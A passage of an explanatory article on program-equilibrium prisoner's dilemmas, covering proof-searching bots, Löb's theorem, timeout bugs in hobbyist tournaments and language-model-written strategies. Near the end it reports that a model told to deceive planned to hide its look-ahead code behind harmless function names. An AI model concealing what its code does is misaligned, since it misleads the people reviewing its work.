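The two programs' limits on proof length don't have to match. Critch considers any two programs A and B that each cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other does, even if they are written in different languages. Each such pair has a threshold *r*, and both programs cooperate whenever both limits are above *r*. If *r* were a million, limits of 2 million and 2 billion would work as well as two equal limits above a million. When programs simulate each other instead, the one with the shorter time budget always runs out of time, however long both budgets are.

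The theorem also requires each program to extend its limit according to the length of the opponent's code. That code contains the opponent's own limit, and a proof about the opponent has to include that limit. If the number had more digits than the proof has room for, the search would fail. When E(*n*) is proportional to *n*, an extension of a little over 6 times the square of the code's length satisfies Critch's condition. For an opponent with 1,000 characters of code, that is about 6 million characters.

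The programs can also choose at random. Critch and colleagues describe a version that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*. With large limits on proof length and *q* = 0.95, two such programs average 2.9 points each.

### Below the threshold

If *k* is too small for the proof, both DUPOCs defect and get 1 each instead of 3. The same happens if only one program's limit is too small. That program finds no proof and defects. The other program then can't prove the false statement that the first cooperates, so it defects too. A limit that is too small therefore never leaves one player with 0 while the other gets 4.

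Nobody has worked out how large the threshold is. Duclaux and colleagues proved the bounded theorem for one specific proof system and checked every step in Lean, a programming language for computer-verified proofs. They replaced the assumption about E(*n*) with a proven bound, which took 96,000 of their roughly 159,000 lines. The bound is a polynomial of degree 16, so, ignoring constant factors, it allows up to 10^48 symbols for checking a proof of 1,000 symbols. The number actually needed may be far smaller, but the bound is little help to an author choosing a limit. Parts of their argument also show that a proof exists without showing how long it is.

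Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold for two such programs as an open problem. Levine suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak proof system, and recording the smallest *k* at which the programs cooperate. Critch and colleagues had already asked for a method to calculate the proof length each search needs.

#### Length is not time

Even a short limit can mean a very long search. Critch and colleagues' sample code tries every combination of Python's 100 printable characters, so a limit of 10 characters gives about 10^20 texts. At a billion texts per second, trying them all would take around 3,200 years.

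The theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, however. Critch and colleagues note that if both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. The right proof depends on the details of both programs, so the programmers would need either to coordinate or to use search methods that find proofs for unfamiliar code. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs with such methods could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave the problem open. Duclaux and colleagues still considered the full search impractical in November 2026, and proved what their programs would do instead of running them.

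### Cooperating unless there is a proof of defection

CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", looks for a proof that its opponent defects against it. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Two CUPODs with large limits defect against each other, although the rule seems friendlier. If there is a short proof that both defect, each finds it and defects, so Löb's theorem applies as before, with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped.

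In both cases, the search brings about what it looks for. This reverses the effect of the default move:

| Default move | Two budgeted FairBots | Two proof searchers with large limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 each | 1 each (CUPOD) |
| Defect | 1 each | 3 each (DUPOC) |

The FairBots' moves come from a timeout, but the proof searchers never reach their defaults because their searches succeed. If the limits were too short for any proof, two CUPODs would both play their default and get 3 each. Longer limits that let both searches succeed lower each payoff to 1.

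Some organisations cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict a defection. If two such organisations opened their records to each other, both could end up defecting. Critch and colleagues therefore advise them to switch to DUPOC-like policies before they become transparent.

CUPOD is also easy to exploit. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates even with the unconditional defector and gets 0, because no proof of defection is that short. A higher limit lets it detect simple defectors, but not one whose code is so complicated that any proof of its defection exceeds the limit.

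#### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests they make opposite moves. However, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker, so a statement and its mirror image might need proofs of different lengths.

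Duclaux and colleagues solved this with a proof system that treats the two moves alike. Each move has its own symbol, and the axioms require one symbol to stand for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. So DUPOC and CUPOD do make opposite moves. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it defects and gets 4, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0, at every limit *k*.

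Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a claim about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had stated that DIMCID cooperates with the unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that with a large limit on proof length it defects against everyone. Any proof that DIMCID defects also proves the conditional, because an "if I cooperate" statement is automatically true when DIMCID doesn't cooperate. Such a proof therefore makes DIMCID defect, and Löb's theorem guarantees that one exists. DUPOC and DIMCID therefore defect against each other and get 1 each, which answers another of Critch and colleagues' open questions.

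### Proving that a search will fail

Showing the text a search finds is enough to prove that the search succeeds, but proving that it fails requires ruling out every text within the limit, which brings back a form of the timeout problem.

Suppose a program searches for a proof that its opponent is an exact copy of CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against DUPOC the search fails, so the program cooperates. But DUPOC will cooperate only if it finds a proof, within the same limit *k*, that this search fails.

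A proof system that contains a contradiction can prove anything, so proving that a search fails also proves that no proof of about the length searched reaches a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues report that nobody knows whether such a proof can itself be about that short. Both programs get 3 if it fits within DUPOC's limit; otherwise DUPOC gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

The same question affects PrudentBot, which exploits unconditional cooperators, as Filan wanted. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against the unconditional defector. Critch and colleagues had asked for a version with a length limit, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one that gets 4 against the unconditional cooperator. But when PrudentBot plays a proof searcher, the second proof must show that the opponent's search fails. Two PrudentBots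 therefore get 3 each if such proofs fit within the limit and 1 each if they don't. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve other programs, and the remaining nine depend on this question.

### A simulator against a proof searcher

Oesterheld proved that DUPOC and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate if neither has a limit on time or proof length. If DUPOC cooperates, so does the FairBot, whether or not it simulates DUPOC. A proof that the FairBot cooperates would therefore make DUPOC cooperate, which would make the FairBot cooperate too, and Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

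DUPOC never runs the FairBot, so there is at most one simulation. But the FairBot has to simulate DUPOC's search. If the search takes 10 million steps and simulating a program takes three times as many steps as running it directly, the FairBot needs 30 million steps.

Suppose the FairBot allows only a million steps and defects after a timeout. Whenever it simulates DUPOC, it runs out of time and defects. The statement that DUPOC is trying to prove is then false, so DUPOC's search fails and DUPOC defects too. At ε = 0.05, DUPOC averages 1.15 points and the FairBot 0.95. Both would have got 3 if the FairBot's budget had been large enough to simulate DUPOC's whole search.

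Raising *k* makes this worse because it lengthens the search. An author who expects the program to meet simulators with short budgets therefore needs a search that ends quickly, while one who expects it to meet other proof searchers should choose a high limit.

### Replacing the simulations with "cooperate"

The inspector in *A failed solution to open-source game theory* was an attempt to keep the proofs easy. Before it checks whether an opponent could defect, it replaces the opponent's simulations of the inspector with "cooperate". Applied to the ε-grounded FairBot, this edit leaves:

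```
with probability ε: return cooperate
return cooperate
```

The edited program no longer runs anything, so there is no nesting and no need for Löb's theorem. The inspector cooperates, and a FairBot with enough time simulates the inspector and copies the result.

The post's edit replaces only simulations of the current game. Suppose an opponent first runs the inspector against the unconditional defector, and cooperates only if the inspector cooperates there. The inspector would defect in that game, so the opponent defects in the real one. If the edit replaced that simulation with "cooperate" too, the opponent would look harmless and could take 4 points. The post would also have to forbid opponents from copying or renaming the inspector's code, since that could hide a simulation from the edit.

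The inspector still fails against its own copy. The copy edits and analyses code but never runs its opponent, so there is nothing to replace. The inspector would have to work out the result of the copy's analysis, which is an analysis of the inspector. It can't, so it defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1.

The post considers replacing an inspection's result with "cooperate", as it does with a simulation's. But an opponent could then rewrite the inspector's code to always defect, inspect the rewritten version, and defect because of what it finds. Replacing the result of that inspection with "cooperate" would hide the defection.

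DUPOC succeeds against its own copy because it keeps the circular reference that the inspector tries to remove. The argument from Löb's theorem only works if the program's move depends on a proof about that same move.

### Programs that are hard to read

All of these methods need code that allows short proofs. Critch and colleagues note that DUPOC doesn't reward an opponent made of "spaghetti code", even one that would cooperate. In that case the opponent gets 0 and DUPOC gets 4.

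A large neural network is an extreme case. Levine writes that even the engineers who design current AI systems often can't understand how the systems reach their answers, except by reading the text they produce while reasoning. The network's code is short, but its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. One can always prove what it outputs on a particular input by writing out every arithmetic operation, but if the network performs a trillion operations, the proof has at least a trillion steps, and simulating the network would be easier. The proof about the counting program was short because one argument covered every pass through the loop, and nobody has a comparable shortcut for proving what a large network will do in a game.

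Duclaux and colleagues hope that research into the internal workings of neural networks will identify features that other programs can reason about. Levine points to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Before finding a proof, a program could use it to estimate how likely its opponent is to cooperate. But if the program cooperated based on such an estimate, it could score 0, which never happens to DUPOC.

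## What happened in tournaments with real time limits?

Since 2013, hobbyists have entered programs that simulate each other in several public tournaments, all with time limits measured in seconds. Many of the failures came from things the theory leaves out, such as error handling and the time it takes to start a simulation.

### The 2013 tournament

Mennen's tournament on LessWrong had 21 entries. Entrants wrote their programs in Racket, a dialect of Lisp, and each program played every other program once. Mennen's rule for silent programs applied to any program that missed the 10-second deadline.

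The three highest scorers ignored the opponent's code and moved at random, with the winner defecting 80 per cent of the time. In the comments under *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, several entrants explain what their programs did, and one reader reports the average scores from 100 reruns of the tournament.

| Entrant | Program | Timer | Score on the day | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
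| Quinn | Sleeps nine seconds, then defects, except against unconditional cooperators | no | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Mimic bot with an extra test | yes | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Random, mostly defects | no | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | Mimic bot with an extra test | yes | 34 | 34.4 |
| So8res | Long program with many special cases | yes | 33 | 32.9 |
| nshepperd | Simulates, but crashes against other simulators | yes | 25 | 26.6 |
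| HonoreDB | Simulates the opponent two or more times | no | 23 | 26.4 |
| Three entrants | Unconditional cooperator | no | 24, 28 and 26 | 26.1 each |

The programs with timers used two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. One thread ran the simulation while the other tracked how long it took. According to one commenter, several of these programs defected if the simulation took too long.

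HonoreDB's program had no timer. It first simulated its opponent twice against a disguised unconditional defector. Against Quinn's program, each simulation took nine seconds. One would have finished a second before the 10-second deadline, but two needed 18 seconds. Quinn reports that HonoreDB's program timed out in that game.

Quinn had heard that opponents might delete the sleep instruction from a program before simulating it, so Quinn's program included a clock check that could be true only if something had interfered with the timing. No opponent tried to delete the instruction.

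Random programs seemed to have beaten the simulators in the original tournament, but only one of its top three stayed in the top five on average across the reruns. Selbram's program, which rose to second place in the reruns, was meant to cooperate with other mimic bots, but it found none that passed its test and defected in every game. A reader who checked its opponents found that nearly all those that cooperated with it would also have cooperated with an unconditional defector. Its high score therefore reflects how many entries cooperated with defectors and doesn't measure how well two mimic bots do against each other.

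BloodyShrimp's extra test looked for a weakness like the countdown's. Some mimic bots give their simulations an edited copy of their own code, so BloodyShrimp's program recorded the length of the opponent's code and defected if that length changed. The test mostly caught simple programs that tested their opponents against a standard cooperator or defector.

One reader who never learned enough Lisp to enter had planned a timeout default that depended on which simulation was slow. If the opponent took too long against a simple defector, the program would defect, since an honest opponent has no reason to be slow there. If the opponent took too long against a mimic bot, the program might cooperate, because two honest simulators can take a long time to simulate each other. A staller could exploit this by answering quickly against defectors and slowly against mimic bots, but its author would have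 to know about the test.

### Two timers, one inside the other

The LessWrong user tetronian2 ran a second tournament in 2014, with programs written in Haskell. Programs could run their opponents' code but not read it. Each match lasted 100 rounds. Defecting against a cooperator earned 5 points, and the other payoffs were the same as those used here. After every program had played every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest played again until one program was left or all the remaining programs tied. Tetronian2 ran the tournament 1,000 times with 11 entries.

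While participants were testing their programs, one of them noticed a program called TrollBot defecting when it should have cooperated. Three programs were involved:

- MirrorBot is a naive FairBot.
- SMB simulates its opponent playing against MirrorBot, and cooperates if the simulation times out.
- TrollBot runs the same kind of simulation. It also cooperates after a timeout, but defects if the simulation returns "cooperate".

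Both SMB and TrollBot allowed 10,000 microseconds, a hundredth of a second. When TrollBot played SMB, the simulations were nested like this:

```
TrollBot                            the real run
  SMB against MirrorBot             limit 1: 10,000 microseconds
    MirrorBot against MirrorBot     limit 2: 10,000 microseconds, set a moment later
```

The innermost simulation is the familiar regress and never finishes. Limit 1 started first, so it should expire first. TrollBot should then get no result and cooperate. Instead, the following happened:

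1. Limit 1 expired, and its timer sent an exception, a signal that makes a program drop what it is doing and jump to the nearest code that handles such signals.
2. The nearest such code belonged to limit 2. It caught every exception, whichever timer had sent it, and reported to SMB that the innermost simulation had timed out.
3. SMB played its timeout default and returned "cooperate" before limit 2 had expired.
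4. TrollBot received this answer in place of a timeout, and defected.

With the payoffs used here, SMB would then earn 0 by cooperating in the real game, and TrollBot would earn 4, when both should have earned 3. When two budgets are equal, neither program should see the other's default, but the fault let TrollBot see SMB's, as if TrollBot had a longer budget.

The participant who diagnosed the fault also proposed a repair, but warned that race conditions would remain. The two timers expire within moments of each other, and the result depends on which expires first.

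### Timeouts as a test for simulators

Two entries used the regress. One, TwoFacedTit, simulated its opponent against MirrorBot and cooperated if this took more than 10 milliseconds. Its author reasoned that an opponent that got stuck was probably simulating TwoFacedTit too, so cooperating was worthwhile. Against faster opponents, it played tit for tat until the last round, when it defected.

DavidMonRoBot, which tied for first place, tested whether its opponent used simulation. It ran the opponent against TimeoutBot, a program that makes anything simulating it run out of time. If the opponent finished within the limit, it had presumably not simulated TimeoutBot, and DavidMonRoBot searched a few rounds ahead for the most profitable way to exploit it. If the opponent timed out, DavidMonRoBot played tit for tat.

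This test can misclassify a simulator as a program that doesn't simulate. If the opponent's own time limit is shorter than the test's, the opponent stops simulating TimeoutBot, plays its default and answers in time. The test also helped little in this tournament. DavidMonRoBot's author counted only three opponents that didn't simulate and thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well.

DavidMonRoBot's test for simulators lowered both programs' scores when it played SimpleTFTseer. SimpleTFTseer simulated the last round in advance, but in the last round it had nothing left to simulate, so DavidMonRoBot would have classed it as a non-simulator and defected. SimpleTFTseer predicted this by simulation in round 1 and defected. The two then defected throughout and got about 100 points each instead of 300.

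DavidMonRoBot kept its own simulations to a few hundred milliseconds so that opponents could simulate it without timing out.

#### The last round as a stopping point

In a match of 100 rounds, a program can also end the regress by simulating later rounds instead of the current one. A participant described a program that cooperates until somebody defects and then always defects. In round 98, it also simulates its opponent in rounds 99 and 100, and defects if it finds a defection or if the simulation times out. It simulates nothing in the last two rounds, so when two copies play each other, the simulation ends after one level and both cooperate throughout.

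If an opponent plans to defect in either of the last two rounds, the program defects in all of the last three. The opponent then gets at most 3 points from those rounds, instead of the 9 it would have earned by cooperating. In the one-shot game, a countdown failed because only the run with the highest count had a payoff. Here round 98 is a real round, so the program can punish a planned defection before it happens. This still works only if the opponent can't tell the simulated rounds from the real ones.

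### Disqualification after one second

The next contests took place on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on predictions. In *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, entrants wrote JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. Matches lasted between 1 and 100 games, with 3 points for defecting on a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. A program that took more than a second or returned an error lost the entire tournament, and the organiser then deleted all the scores and restarted the tournament without it.

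The organiser removed 20 of the 62 submissions, mostly for syntax errors or for changing variables in the tournament's code. The organiser listed no removals for exceeding the one-second limit, although the only reason given for one removal was "daring to simulate" another entry.

This penalty makes a timeout far worse than a defection. If an opponent runs forever in simulations but answers at once in the real game, a simulator without a timer would lose all 42 of its matches, while the opponent would break no rule. Two public entries scheduled an empty function to run 750 milliseconds later. If this was meant to delay a simulator, it didn't work, because JavaScript runs the code that follows without waiting.

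The winning entry, by a user called Multicore, simulated its opponent to predict the opponent's next move, and then the opponent's next two moves if Multicore's program defected twice. If the predictions were cooperate, defect, defect, it played tit for tat, and otherwise it defected. It therefore cooperated with opponents that punish defection and exploited those that cooperate regardless.

The winner's code avoided the regress by giving the simulated opponent the source code of tit for tat instead of the winner's own. If that opponent ran a simulation too, it would simulate tit for tat, which simulates nothing, so even a copy of the winner would finish after two levels. However, an opponent could fool this test by cooperating only with tit for tat. The winner cooperated if a simulation produced an error, but it had no default for a simulation that never ended.

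Multicore also avoided the organiser's simulation function, because a program could tell from the function's name that it was being simulated. The entry included its own version within the 240 characters.

#### When 200 milliseconds is too short

For its second contest, Manifold added a function that simulates a program for a chosen number of milliseconds and returns "null" if the program doesn't answer in time. Instead of being disqualified, a program that failed to answer within a second got 0 points for that game, and its opponent got 3, whatever move the opponent had made. Since 3 was the highest payoff in the game, an entrant gained more by making an opponent time out than by cooperating with it. This is a stronger version of the incentive that Fortnow's rule creates.

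Multicore tried the new function and found that it regularly timed out on simple programs, even with a limit of 200 milliseconds. The organiser blamed the time needed to start a separate process for each program. Multicore's laptop played about 200 matches in an hour, or one every 18 seconds. Matches averaged about 50 games, so each game took roughly a third of a second, and a limit of 200 milliseconds left little time for anything but starting the processes.

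Such a delay would have ruled out random stopping. If each simulation takes 200 milliseconds to start, at most four nested simulations fit into one second. An ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 would miss the deadline in 59 per cent of games. With this contest's payoffs, defecting against the program becomes worthwhile once ε exceeds 1/2, and even at 1/2 the program would miss the deadline in 3 per cent of games.

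### Programs written by language models

Recent experiments with language models mostly have rules that keep the regress from starting. In their prompts, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggested analysing the opponent's code with a standard Python tool and offered no function for running it.

The models could also predict their opponents between matches, because each model saw its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. That previous program could no longer change in response. The programs examined each other's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, as the models came to rely on the history of play.

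One program did look ahead. A model instructed to deceive where that helped wrote it for the Coin Game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid. For each of its own possible moves, the program predicted the opponent's reply with a rule copied from the opponent's previous program. The rule runs no other program, so the prediction always ends after one level, but it may be wrong about the opponent's current program. The model also planned to hide the look-ahead behind harmless function names.

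In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Pairs of independently written programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves over ten matches of 20 rounds. Independently written programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would almost certainly have defected throughout. The prompt suggested a fallback, such as tit for tat or defection, to use when the comparison was inconclusive rather than when time ran out.

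A language model can also predict a program by reading it, which avoids the loops that running it can cause. On 239 strategies for the repeated game, the best model was right 88 per cent of the time about whether a strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. This task is easier than predicting another simulator, because an unconditional cooperator doesn't react to its opponent.

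Other experiments avoid mutual simulation in different ways. In *RevengeBench* (2026), a language model revises a program to beat a target that never adapts to it, sometimes with access to the target's code. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), the models themselves play, choosing each move from the history of earlier rounds, so neither player has any code to run. Duclaux and colleagues exclude simulators because they can recurse forever. None of these experiments tests what a timeout default does when two programs simulate each other.

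### How much a ranking can tell

The three programs that always cooperated in the 2013 tournament were identical, yet they scored 24, 28 and 26. Over 100 reruns, their average scores differed by less than 0.1. Luck alone could therefore produce a four-point gap, which is larger than the three points that separated first place from third.

The scores also depend on which programs enter. Oesterheld told Filan that many programs in the early tournament searched for particular words in the opponent's code, and called the resulting dynamics "a little bit nonsense". One entrant submitted an unconditional cooperator partly because they didn't know Scheme, the Lisp dialect Racket is based on. Few programs seriously simulated their opponents, so a program that cooperates well with other simulators had little chance to do so.

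Prizes for the highest rank also distort play, because they reward programs for lowering their rivals' scores. In 2014, a program called TatForTit defected on CheeseBot in round 98, and both then defected to the end. TatForTit got 298 points instead of 300, and CheeseBot got 293. Losing 2 points so that a rival loses 7 is worthwhile in an elimination tournament, though not for someone who cares only about points. The defection helped TatForTit win outright in 32 of the 1,000 runs.

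On Manifold, each person could submit three programs and bet on the result. Some entries cooperated only with particular opponents. Filan, who came third, realised afterwards that the best plan was to bet on the likely winner and submit two programs that cooperated only with it. Multicore's program would still have come first without the points it got from such programs.

The contests are better evidence about implementation, because even with few entrants, a single crash or a timer that catches the wrong signal proves that a design can fail that way.

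### Seconds or steps

All these tournaments measured time with a clock. Mennen had Racket free unused memory before each run to keep the timing consistent, but clocks still leave some variation, which limits counted in steps would have avoided. In 2014, TwoFacedTit and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot met in all 1,000 runs. Each defected on the other for no apparent reason exactly once, in different runs. TwoFacedTit made no random choices, so a participant suspected unusual processing times. One of these defections, in round 43, eliminated VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot from a run in which it would normally have tied for first place.

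In the discussion before the 2013 tournament, a reader pointed out that a simulator could show its opponent a clock that runs too fast. The opponent's timers would then expire early, and the simulator would learn the opponent's timeout default without waiting. This wouldn't work on a program that can't read a clock and counts steps instead.

But an organiser who counts steps has to decide how to count sleeping. Quinn's program spent nine seconds on a single sleep instruction. If that counts as one step, a simulator with a budget of 1,000 steps can wait nine seconds and still have nearly all its budget left. The organiser has to ban the instruction, skip the wait or count the wait as extra steps.

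Step counts would also have helped in Manifold's second contest, because starting a process would not have used up the simulated program's time budget. But the matches would have taken just as long, and the language would have needed a way to count steps. A clock is easier for a volunteer organiser because it doesn't need that support from the language.

Counting steps instead of seconds would not by itself have prevented the 2014 fault. If the inner limit catches the outer limit's signal, the result is wrong whether the limits are set in steps or seconds. But with step limits the fault would have repeated exactly on every run, making it much easier to find.
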